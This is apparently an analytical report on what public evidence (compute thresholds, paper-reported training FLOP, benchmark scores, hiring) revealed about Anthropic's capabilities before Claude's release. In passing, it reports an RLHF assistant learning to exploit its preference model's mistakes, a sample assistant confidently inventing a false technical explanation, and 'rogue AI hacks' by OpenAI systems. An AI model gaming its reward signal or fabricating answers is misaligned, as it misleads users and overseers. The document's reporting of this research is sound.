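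Even a model above the thresholds could have stayed unknown to the public. Developers reported to the federal government under the American order. SB 53 exempts the summaries on internal use from California's public records law, and it requires a public report on a new model only when the developer deploys it. The EU comes closest to public disclosure, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. With a lower threshold, then, officials would in most cases have learned about the first Claude, but the public would still have had to wait for Anthropic to disclose it.

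### If lawmakers had set a threshold in 2022

It is arguably unfair to test 2022 models against thresholds from 2023 and later, because lawmakers chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ with GPT-4 and its successors in mind and would have chosen lower ones in 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the largest well-known model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By that estimate, the American threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's compute, and the European one was about half of it. The next table applies the same two ratios to the largest language model in the public record at earlier dates, to show what equivalent thresholds would have been.

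| Date of the imaginary rule | Largest known training run (FLOP) | Threshold at the American ratio | Threshold at the European ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | GPT-3, 3.14 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Early 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG, 8.6 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| May 2022 | PaLM, 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The reply works in only one of the six cases. A European-style rule from early 2021 would have caught Anthropic's runs if they were in the upper part of the estimated range. By early 2022 the same approach would have set the threshold slightly too high, and after PaLM it would have been at least four times too high. An American-style rule would have missed the runs by a factor of five or more at every date.

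The first Claude could again be an exception. If Anthropic used just twice the maximum compute the papers imply, a threshold based on the European ratio would have covered the model in early 2022, but not after PaLM came out. Lawmakers could also have ignored these ratios and required a report for any model on the scale of GPT-3. That would have been defensible at the time, since few organizations had trained such a model. But lawmakers would have had to act before any chatbot made the subject urgent, and then keep the threshold fixed while the largest training runs grew eightfold in two years.

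Even a well-placed threshold would have measured compute rather than ability. Chinchilla was a better model than Gopher but used about the same compute, so a threshold set just above Gopher's compute would have missed it too.

### Compute thresholds in December 2026

The federal government has not replaced the revoked order, and the states have moved ahead. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as the inspiration for the other two laws. It also says that California still faces several design choices, including which companies the policies should cover.

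Compute is not the only limit on what such a law covers. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's AI systems earlier that year. Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) went much further, recommending baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". These recommendations are not law. Of all the measures described here, independent testing during training would have been the most likely to give an outsider access to the first Claude in 2022, if it had applied to a company of Anthropic's size.

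Anthropic has since given a reason to doubt the thresholds themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, says that outside estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Kaplan also says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* led with that figure.

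SB 53 counts later stages such as reinforcement learning, as well as the original training, toward a model's compute, so it matters whether Anthropic's figure includes them. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points to a clarification on social media that it does. If so, most of the year's Claude models fall below California's threshold for a frontier model, more than three years after the White House first chose the same threshold. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold, but the duties attached to each frontier model would not apply to models below it.

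In the same discussion, backslashN calls this very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, answers that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above 10²⁶. That is a fair reading and makes the statement less dramatic, but the threshold is still a poor test of capability, since Kaplan says some of the models below it pushed the frontier forward.

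Others still use much higher numbers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵, saying it was about 100 times below the leading models. That would put those models at roughly 10²⁷, at least ten times what Kaplan gives for most of the year's Claude models. Both statements could be true if Sacks meant only the very largest models, perhaps from other companies. Still, such a wide gap between a former government adviser's figure and a developer's shows how little anyone outside the laboratories knows about training compute. Google and Amazon could check some of Anthropic's figures against their own records, but the public cannot.

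Kaplan was describing recent models, so his statement does not directly correct any estimate for 2022. How much his warning applies to those earlier estimates depends on how outsiders made them. The Series A could have paid for a training run of up to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an outsider who judged by the funding could have guessed at least 26 times what the early papers imply. The papers gave the number of parameters, so an outsider who used them had to guess only the amount of training text. That left much less room for error, at least for the models Anthropic had written about.

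## Model size and training compute reported in the early papers

Outsiders could learn more about Anthropic's models from its early papers than from its funding or suppliers. The first paper stated the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and an appendix listed the training compute. However, readers could not tell whether the largest model in a paper was the largest Anthropic had. In three of the six relevant papers from December 2021 to May 2022, the largest model was smaller than one Anthropic had already described publicly.

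### The 52-billion-parameter model

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues studied seven language models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. They trained every model on 400 billion tokens without repeating any text. Most of the tokens came from filtered web pages and books, and about a tenth were Python code.

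A reader could check the parameter count from the design. The models are transformers, which pass lists of numbers through a stack of layers. The length of each list is the model's width. In every layer, a part called attention moves information between tokens and has 4 × width² parameters. A second part expands each list to four times its length and shrinks it again, which takes another 8 × width². The largest model had 64 layers and a width of 8,192:

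N = 12 × 64 × 8,192² ≈ 51.5 billion parameters

The usual formula then gives the compute:

C ≈ 6 × (51.5 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.24 × 10²³ FLOP

Using the rounded figure of 52 billion parameters gives 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP, and the table in the appendix lists 1.2 × 10²³. The formula leaves out the part of attention compute that grows with the length of text a model reads at once, here 8,192 tokens, but including it would add at most a twelfth to the largest model's total. Training all seven models took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

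If Anthropic used A100 chips at 40% of peak speed, training the largest model took about 276,000 chip-hours, which would cost $550,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Training would have taken 11 days on 1,024 chips or just over six weeks on 256.

The 52-billion-parameter model was too big to train on a single chip. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. That comes to more than 800 gigabytes, and the largest A100 chip holds 80. Anthropic therefore had to split the model across at least 11 chips and synchronize their work, and it needed many more to finish in a reasonable time.

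The paper's credits show that Anthropic had people who could do this. Tom Henighan managed a research cluster and studied the numerical stability of large training runs, and Nicholas Joseph was central to building the distributed training system. Two months later, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) named similar skills and low-level GPU programming as a barrier to entry for other developers. In the version revised that October, they put the cost of training models like GPT-3 at $1 million to $10 million. The low end fits the rental prices above. Their experiments used Askell and colleagues' models, which again had at most 52 billion parameters.

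### Papers about smaller models

In the second paper of December 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed toy models to work out how a language model computes its predictions. These models had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. The paper gave no evidence of Anthropic's ability to train large models, but it promised that a forthcoming paper would deal with "much larger and more realistic models".

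*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 8 March 2022) studied components that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. The largest of its 34 models had 13 billion parameters, a quarter of the size of the largest model in Askell and colleagues' December paper. The bigger models came from that December set, and the layer counts support this. Anthropic kept the width at 128 times the number of layers, so the number of layers alone determines a model's size. The six models with 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 layers match the six smallest in the December table, which also lists a 64-layer model.

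The study probably left out the 52-billion-parameter model because testing it would have taken too much computation. The study's best evidence came from switching off one attention head (a unit of the attention part) at a time and measuring the effect on 10,000 examples, at many stages of training. A larger model has more heads, and each test takes longer, so the total computation grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. Going from 13 billion to 52 billion parameters would multiply it by more than six. Olsson and colleagues ran these tests only on their small models and used weaker, correlational evidence for the rest, so a larger model would have added little to their case.

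The same paper describes a sudden change in the models at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for large models was "maybe 1-2%" of the way through training. That implies a total of about 250 billion tokens. A reader who relied on this indirect estimate and had missed the December paper would have underestimated the amount of training text by more than a third.

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, May 2022) used even smaller models to test what happens when a small part of the training text repeats many times. The researchers needed many separate training runs, so they kept each one small, with up to about a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The largest runs took around 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 1/200 of the compute used for the 52-billion-parameter model.

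This paper's credits mention a "scaling team" and name Sam McCandlish as the leader of pretraining, the first stage of training, which produces a base model. At least 11 of the 18 authors worked on pretraining, its software or the cluster, at a company with about 40 employees. That is more specialists than anyone needs to train billion-parameter models. Some of the credit was probably for work done in 2021, but a careful reader could have taken the list as a sign that Anthropic was still working on large training runs.

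### The same size, with twice the text

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) again reported no model larger than 52 billion parameters. It described the models behind two other assistants, Google's LaMDA and OpenAI's InstructGPT, as "somewhat larger". For InstructGPT, this understated the difference, because OpenAI had built it from GPT-3-type models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's.

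In July 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, also stopped at 52 billion. But they had trained their models on 850 billion tokens, "rather than the 400B tokens" of the April work, and otherwise used the same design and training setup. Their statement confirms both token counts, and the larger one gives

C ≈ 6 × (52 × 10⁹) × (850 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

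Anthropic's largest published model had the same number of parameters in July 2022 as in December 2021, but it was trained with more than twice as much compute. The evidence for the increase was one sentence in a paper about whether models can judge their own answers. Anthropic revised that paper in November 2022, so the compute figure was public by then at the latest.

| Public from | Paper | Largest model | Training compute (FLOP) |
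|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Askell and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| December 2021 | Elhage and colleagues | Two layers | Negligible |
| February 2022 | Ganguli and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| March 2022 | Olsson and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 3.0 × 10²² |
| April 2022 | Bai and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| May 2022 | Hernandez and colleagues | About 1 billion parameters | 6 × 10²⁰ |
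| July 2022 | Kadavath and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | 2.7 × 10²³ |

### Compared with GPT-3 and PaLM

The next table compares Anthropic's largest published run with GPT-3 and with the largest run that any developer had published by the same date.

| Date | Anthropic's largest published run (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute | Largest published run by any developer (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
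| December 2021 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 40% | Megatron-Turing NLG, 8.6 × 10²³ | 7 times |
| May 2022 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 40% | PaLM, 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 20 times |
| July 2022 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 85% | PaLM, 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 10 times |

Judging by the third column, Anthropic appears to have scaled up quickly. It started at the beginning of 2021, published a training run with 40% of GPT-3's compute within a year, and published one with 85% about seven months later. Few organizations had published larger runs. Ganguli and colleagues found nine models "of GPT-3 scale" (100 billion to 530 billion parameters) that had been announced since GPT-3. These came from eight developers or partnerships, all of them large technology companies or their subsidiaries except AI21 Labs.

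The July model also had a better balance of training data and model size than GPT-3. It was trained on about 16 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 suggested by the rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla work. If the rule holds, the July model should have been better than GPT-3 despite using slightly less compute. Even the 2021 model had about eight tokens per parameter, more than four times as many as GPT-3. Anthropic may have foreseen the benefit of more data, or the ratio may have resulted from training all seven models on the same text so that they could be compared.

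Anthropic appears to lag in the last column. In May 2022, its largest published run was smaller than one OpenAI had described two years earlier, and the largest known run was 20 times as large, up from 7 times five months before. Even the July figure was only about a tenth of PaLM's compute. An outsider who assumed these figures covered everything Anthropic had would have concluded that it was a capable laboratory well behind the frontier.

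### Why the published size was only a minimum

The papers gave good reason to doubt that conclusion. Someone who read only the May 2022 paper and assumed its largest model was Anthropic's largest would have underestimated the parameter count by a factor of about 50 and the training compute by a factor of about 200, although the correct figures had been public since December 2021. Researchers chose models to suit their experiments, and a smaller model often worked better.

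Money was not the limit either. The chips for the 52-billion-parameter model would have cost $550,000, less than half a percent of the $124 million that Anthropic was known to have raised by December 2021. There is slight evidence to the contrary in that Askell and colleagues left this model out of one comparison because generating the computer code for it would have taken too much compute. The researchers were evidently working within some limit, but the cluster could have been either small or busy with other work.

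Ganguli and colleagues' list included no Anthropic model, but it was a timeline of "public disclosures", so it would not have included a large model that Anthropic had kept private.

Still, the absence of a larger model from a paper is better evidence that Anthropic didn't have one in some cases than in others. In the interpretability papers it is almost no evidence. Ganguli and colleagues, however, argued that some abilities appear suddenly and only in very large models, and took their three main examples from published results by OpenAI, DeepMind and Google. A 200-billion-parameter model of their own would have let them look for such jumps directly. Bai and colleagues also had reason to use the best model available, since they were comparing their assistant with ones built on bigger models. Anthropic might have held back results from a larger model under its policy of not publishing work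 that advances capabilities, but in both papers it published a good deal about what its 52-billion-parameter models could do. Anthropic therefore probably did not have a much larger model ready for research by the end of 2021. The papers are much weaker evidence about the spring of 2022, because a model finished then would have come too late for most of them.

### How long the papers lagged behind training

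Anthropic did not exist until about 11 months before it published the December 2021 model, so it can't have started training the model earlier than that. Training and publication were probably still several months apart. After the basic training, Askell and colleagues trained some versions of their models on another 100 billion tokens of Python and others on rankings from websites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, then tested the results.

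For other models, the papers give a minimum delay between training and publication. The 13-billion-parameter model in the March 2022 paper existed by December 2021, so it was at least three months old. In May, Hernandez and colleagues explained that they had given models of every size the same amount of text because they trained them before DeepMind released its Chinchilla results in late March. Those models were therefore at least seven weeks old. The models in the April paper had the same parameter and token counts as the December models. If they were the same models, they were at least four months old.

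Such delays were normal in the field. Gopher's was a year and GPT-4's was seven months. An outsider in May 2022 should therefore have read Anthropic's papers as describing the company in the second half of 2021.

The delay explains only part of the gap. The compute used in the largest published training run tripled between October 2021 and April 2022. If Anthropic's training compute had grown at the same rate since its December paper, its newest run would have used about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, still only a seventh of PaLM's. The July figure, 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, was somewhat lower than this projection.

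To match PaLM by May 2022, Anthropic would have needed to increase its compute 20-fold in about half a year. At the same speed as before, that would have taken 4,096 A100s about eight weeks. The company could afford this, and its staff had already split a large model across many chips, although managing thousands for two months is harder than managing a few hundred. The papers did not rule out such a run, but the only hint of one was the list of pretraining staff in the May paper. Anthropic trained the first Claude that spring.

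## What the 2022 papers showed the models could do

From April 2022, Anthropic's papers showed that the company had a working chat assistant. A November paper was the first to give an exact exam score that readers could compare with those of rival models. The assistant scored about the same as Gopher and lower than Chinchilla.

### How Anthropic trained the April assistant

In the April paper, Bai and colleagues started with a 52-billion-parameter model that they had trained to respond as if it had just read several examples of a polite, helpful assistant at work. They then improved it using the judgments of crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks), recruited mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The crowdworkers asked the model for help with anything that could be done in text. At each turn they saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation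 from there. In a second version of the task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

Anthropic selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not check their choices. Its researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' and agreed with them only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The assistant therefore learned from a large but very noisy set of data, with about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

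The comparisons trained a preference model, which reads a conversation and scores the last reply. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning. If replies A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

A reply that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher, with a small penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

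The assistant may learn to exploit the preference model's mistakes. To measure this, the researchers split their data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They used one to train the assistant and the other only to score it. The two sets of scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave the assistant higher scores than the other one did.

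Anthropic tried to reduce this problem with weekly updates. For about five weeks, it gave crowdworkers its latest assistants, added their comparisons to the data, and trained new preference models and assistants. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred an assistant trained partly on the later comparisons to one trained only on the earliest.

For an outsider, these updates were a stronger sign of progress than the test results. They showed that by April 2022 Anthropic could run several versions of a 52-billion-parameter chatbot at once for people outside the company, and replace them every week. Anthropic had much of what it needed to run a product, though its few users were paid to use the chatbot.

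### Compared with its base model and with human writers

Bai and colleagues tested the assistant on seven standard sets of questions, including MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects. When the prompt contained no solved examples, RLHF improved the 52-billion-parameter model's results on every set except TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. RLHF made little difference on average when the prompt included examples, which suggests that RLHF mainly made the model's existing knowledge easier to reach. The paper gave the scores in graphs, so readers could only estimate them.

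The results for code were similar. The researchers applied the same RLHF to models with extra training on Python and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer checks by running the answers. The largest model improved, even though the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code. But the gain was modest, and adding a few example conversations to the original code model's prompt helped slightly more.

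These results showed how much RLHF had changed the model, but not how the model ranked against others. The paper came closest to a ranking in its discussion of size. RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse at standard tests, and Bai and colleagues called this a case where "models near the state-of-the-art may have been necessary" to learn the right lesson. They evidently considered their own model near the state of the art, which was generous given that Google published PaLM, with ten times as many parameters, the same month.

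Anthropic also hired professional writers to write ideal assistant replies, then asked crowdworkers to compare them with the model's. The crowdworkers preferred the model's replies about 56% of the time, and those of a version trained only to be helpful 51% of the time. To avoid showing only the model's best replies, the researchers generated 17 for each prompt, ranked them with the preference model and used the middle one.

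The paper gave good reasons to discount the near tie with professional writers. Many of the writers' questions were easy for a model, and the researchers said they could think of many questions that would favor the humans. The results were also inconsistent, because the helpful-only version did worse against the writers even though crowdworkers otherwise found it more helpful.

The sample conversations give a better idea of what the assistant was like to use. It wrote an email offering a job candidate a different role, then added a joke on request. It summarized the novel *Blood Meridian* in the voice of a valley girl and again in the style of Bertrand Russell. It also insisted that five is greater than seven. When a researcher challenged this, it gave a muddled explanation and ended by calling five the smaller number.

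In another sample, a researcher asked why a program running on the cluster software Kubernetes was not receiving its shutdown signal. The assistant suggested that Kubernetes was not passing the signal on. When the researcher objected that this contradicted the official documentation, the assistant invented a technical reason why the documentation was usually wrong. ChatGPT users that winter would have recognized this mixture of fluency and confident error. The exchange also shows that Anthropic's staff were trying the assistant on their own engineering problems.

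### What the models knew

In July, Kadavath and colleagues studied whether a model can tell when it is right, mostly using base models. In one experiment, the model answered questions in areas including trivia, arithmetic and programming, then judged whether each of its answers was true. The answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated more than 50% likely to be true were correct much more often than its answers overall.

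In another experiment, the researchers collected 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict how often it would be right. Its score was the probability that it assigned higher confidence to a random question it could usually answer than to one it usually couldn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.864 on new trivia questions and, without further training, 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.624 on GSM8k, a set of school-level math word problems.

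The model's confidence that it knew an answer also changed with new information in the prompt. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing the answer. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame, its estimate rose to 78%.

This paper also contained some evidence of the model's general ability, though few readers would have looked for it there. The model was weak at mathematics. It solved so few GSM8k problems more than half the time that the researchers sometimes lowered their cutoff to a quarter. Its accuracy on MMLU also fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced the last option, so its exam results depended partly on the right answer being listed. However, it could use articles of up to 7,000 tokens, more than three times what GPT-3 could process at once.

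*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), released in November, gave the exact exam score. It studied how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant, then answered a different set alone. The questions came from two tests, MMLU and QuALITY. The QuALITY questions were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and crowdworkers had only five minutes to read and answer.

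| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, no examples | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, five solved examples | 61.9% | Not tested |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone, which is good evidence that it was useful. The size of the gain is less certain because each group answered only 100 questions, so chance could move its score by up to about eight points either way. Bowman and colleagues also left out one of the five participants on each test because that person scored far above the others without help and beat the model's best result.

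Participants wrote in their notes that they learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They found that it corrected itself when they pointed out an error, but it also went along with their misunderstandings.

### The comparison with rival models

Developers usually reported MMLU results with five solved examples in the prompt, so 61.9% is the right figure to compare.

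| Model | MMLU score | Score public from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 2020 |
| Gopher | About 60% | December 2021 |
| Chinchilla | 67.5% | March 2022 |
| Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter assistant | 61.9% | November 2022 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | March 2023 |

The conditions differed because Anthropic used a smaller set of MMLU questions that researchers reserve for development, and a corrected version of the test from August 2022. So a difference of a point or two means little, but the larger gaps are informative. The assistant scored far higher than GPT-3, although its published training runs had used less compute. It matched Gopher with less than a quarter of the parameters and scored more than five points below Chinchilla, which DeepMind had described eight months earlier.

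From this score alone, an outsider in November 2022 would have placed Anthropic among the stronger laboratories but not at the front. The later figure for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, supports that judgment because it was eight points higher than the score of the assistant in the paper.

The score was not necessarily the best Anthropic could achieve, however, because Bowman and colleagues needed a model with limited ability. It had to know more than ordinary people but still make frequent mistakes, or the participants would have had nothing to add.

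The paper also credited most of its listed authors with developing "otherwise-unpublished models or infrastructure" that made the work possible. The phrase is ambiguous, but it suggests that the assistant in this paper may have been newer than the ones Anthropic had already described.

### Resisting attack and correcting itself

The other papers of late 2022 tested behavior more than knowledge. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models say something harmful, a practice called red teaming. The models came in three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and four types:

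- a plain model with one example conversation in its prompt
- a model with 14 examples of good behavior in its prompt
- a model that wrote 16 replies, from which a preference model picked the least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF

Workers did not know which model they had. After each conversation they rated their success from 0 to 4.

RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other three types. Models that picked from 16 replies were the hardest to attack at any size, but often because they dodged the question. The RLHF result mattered most to outsiders because it meant that Anthropic's largest RLHF model was also its safest, so the company did not have to choose a weaker model to get a safer one.

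In *Constitutional AI*, published in December after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make an assistant harmless without asking people to label any harmful replies. They wrote 16 short principles. A helpful assistant answered each of about 183,000 provocative requests, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

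They then had this new model write pairs of replies to harmful requests, and a separate model chose the reply that better followed one of the principles. These choices replaced the crowdworkers' judgments of harmfulness in training the preference model, though people still judged helpfulness. The last step was reinforcement learning, as in the April paper.

In more than 18,000 comparisons, crowdworkers found the new assistants less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human feedback. The new assistants almost never dodged a question, but too much training made them preachy, and some told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Part of the new assistants' advantage came from instructions telling the crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained an objection over ones that simply refused. The older type of assistant had learned from the choices of the April workers, who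 had not received that instruction.

The method needed a model that could follow instructions through several steps and judge text nearly as well as a paid worker. Small models were worse at this. Bai and colleagues said they had improved their base models since April but did not say how. They expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to identify the better reply as well as preference models trained on human judgments did, but they did not test any models that large.

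The last paper of the group, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, also came out in December. The researchers had language models write the tests. Anthropic later said that this work and Constitutional AI would not have been possible without its earlier work on RLHF. Outsiders could learn from the two papers that Anthropic was using its assistants to do part of its own research.

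### What Anthropic chose not to publish

None of the six papers set out to compare Anthropic's assistant with a competitor's. Anthropic did not explain its publication policy until 8 March 2023, when *Core views on AI safety* divided the company's research into three kinds. Anthropic generally did not publish "capabilities" research, which makes models better at any sort of task, and it was careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even without a paper. It published "alignment capabilities" research, which develops ways to make models helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which checks whether those methods work.

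RLHF and Constitutional AI belong to the second kind, and red teaming and model-written tests to the third. Anthropic admitted that the boundary between the second kind and capabilities research was disputed, since RLHF also makes models more commercially valuable. Because of this overlap, reporting that RLHF made an assistant more helpful also revealed that Anthropic had a helpful assistant, though the company could easily leave out how it compared with others.

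In the April paper, crowdworkers compared Anthropic's models with each other and with hired writers, but not with InstructGPT, an assistant OpenAI was already selling. Bai and colleagues did print their model's answers to prompts from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Google's LaMDA paper. Readers could compare the answers themselves, but this was a poor substitute for a controlled comparison.

The policy may not fully explain the missing rankings. A researcher who wants to know whether RLHF works should compare a model before and after RLHF, and a competitor's model adds little to that. A company with a mediocre assistant would also have had a reason to avoid comparisons. The missing rankings were therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's assistant was good or bad, especially before March 2023, when readers did not know there was a policy.

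### Whether the released conversations looked like ChatGPT

Readers could look beyond the samples Anthropic chose to show. The company released its helpfulness data with the April paper, including the crowdworkers' messages and both replies at each turn. The paper described 118,000 comparisons, or roughly 30,000 conversations at about four comparisons each. In September, Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 red-team conversations, which they believed were the only public set of attacks on a model trained with RLHF to be safe.

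Most of these conversations did not come from Anthropic's best assistants:

| Released data | Total | From RLHF assistants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons, April 2022 | About 118,000 | About 22,000 | 19% |
| Red-team conversations, September 2022 | 38,961 | 7,871 | 20% |
| Red-team conversations, 52-billion-parameter RLHF assistant only | 38,961 | 3,081 | 8% |

Someone who opened the files at random would usually have seen an earlier or simpler model. In the red-team data, the workers' job was also to make the model behave badly, and they chose the more harmful reply at every turn. For both reasons, the files made the assistant look worse than it was.

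Even so, a careful reader of the April paper and its data could have recognized the kind of product ChatGPT would be. Both were public more than seven months before OpenAI released it. They showed one assistant that answered questions, wrote and edited text, helped with code, remembered earlier turns in a conversation and refused some requests. Anthropic also described the whole training process.

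Quality was harder to judge, because readers of the transcripts could see only how a model had answered other people's questions and couldn't ask their own. The April assistant's answers were also short, because Anthropic limited them to 128 tokens, or about 100 words, during reinforcement learning. ChatGPT could write whole essays and long programs. Readers couldn't tell from the files whether Anthropic's assistant would do the same with a higher limit.

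## Hiring and training data as outside signals

Training a large model takes people who know how to do it and a great deal of text, as well as money and chips. Outsiders had some evidence about Anthropic's people and text. The table shows when each signal became public and how long that was before Claude's release in March 2023.

| Signal | Public from | Did it separate a frontier developer from a research laboratory? | Warning |
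|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' work on GPT-3 and scaling laws | May 2021 | Partly, because it showed that they had the skill | 21 months |
| Paid workers testing Anthropic's models | December 2021 | No | 15 months |
| Amount of book text used in training | December 2021 | Barely | 15 months |
| Founders' interview about their models and hiring | March 2022 | Better than the others, because it revealed what they were aiming for | 12 months |
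| A staff of 35 to 40 | March and April 2022 | No | 11 to 12 months |
| Downloads of millions of pirated books | 2025 | Barely | None |

### What the founders had done at OpenAI

In its May 2021 funding announcement, Anthropic credited its team with earlier research on GPT-3 and scaling laws but did not say who had done what. Readers could find that in the contribution lists of the GPT-3 paper and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

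| Founder | Work on GPT-3 | Work on scaling laws |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Designed and led the research, and helped build the training system | Gave guidance throughout |
| Tom Brown | Helped build the training system and ran training experiments | Helped write an efficient version of the model's code |
| Jared Kaplan | Predicted, with McCandlish, that a giant model would keep improving, and helped choose its size and data | Led the research with McCandlish |
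| Sam McCandlish | The same, and led the analysis of scaling | Led the research with Kaplan |
| Jack Clark | Led the analysis of ethical impacts | None listed |
| Christopher Olah | None listed | None listed |
| Daniela Amodei | None listed | None listed |

Ben Mann also moved to Anthropic. He had helped build GPT-3's training system and had collected and cleaned its training text. Only four people ran the experiments for GPT-3's main training stage, and three of them (Dario Amodei, Brown and Mann) are credited in Anthropic's first paper, from December 2021.

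Their experience shortened the path to a large model in several ways. Developers measure how badly a model predicts the next token with a number called the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls smoothly as training compute grows:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C the compute, provided that the developer chooses the best model size for each budget. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by about 29%. For about $550 of chip time, a thousandth of the estimate for Anthropic's first 52-billion-parameter model, its engineers could have trained a much smaller one and used the result to forecast how well the large one should do. If the large run then fell short, they would know that something was wrong. They could also find out early, because the first part of a training run roughly predicts the rest.

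Because of the same research, Anthropic did not have to search for the right design. Kaplan and colleagues found that the ratio of a model's width to its number of layers could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss. Anthropic cited this work as its reason for keeping the proportions of its own models fixed.

These findings had been public since January 2020, so the founders' advantage was experience. After training GPT-3, for example, OpenAI's researchers found that a bug had left material from some of the tests in the training text, and training the model again would have cost too much. Researchers who have dealt with such a mistake will probably check more carefully the next time.

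Anthropic did not get the whole GPT-3 team, though. Scott Gray, who wrote the fast code for GPT-3's chips, and the six engineers who tuned OpenAI's computing clusters do not appear in the credits of Anthropic's first paper. Experience with GPT-3 was not essential either, since several other organizations had trained models of that size by early 2022. Even before Anthropic published anything, the founders' record was good evidence that the company could train a large model. It was weaker evidence that Anthropic was training one, because people with the same background could have chosen to study small models, as Olah's team partly did.

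### The March 2022 interview

The founders gave the best evidence of their intentions in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a two-hour podcast interview released on 4 March 2022 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In it, Dario Amodei described the company as a bet on "scaling plus safety".

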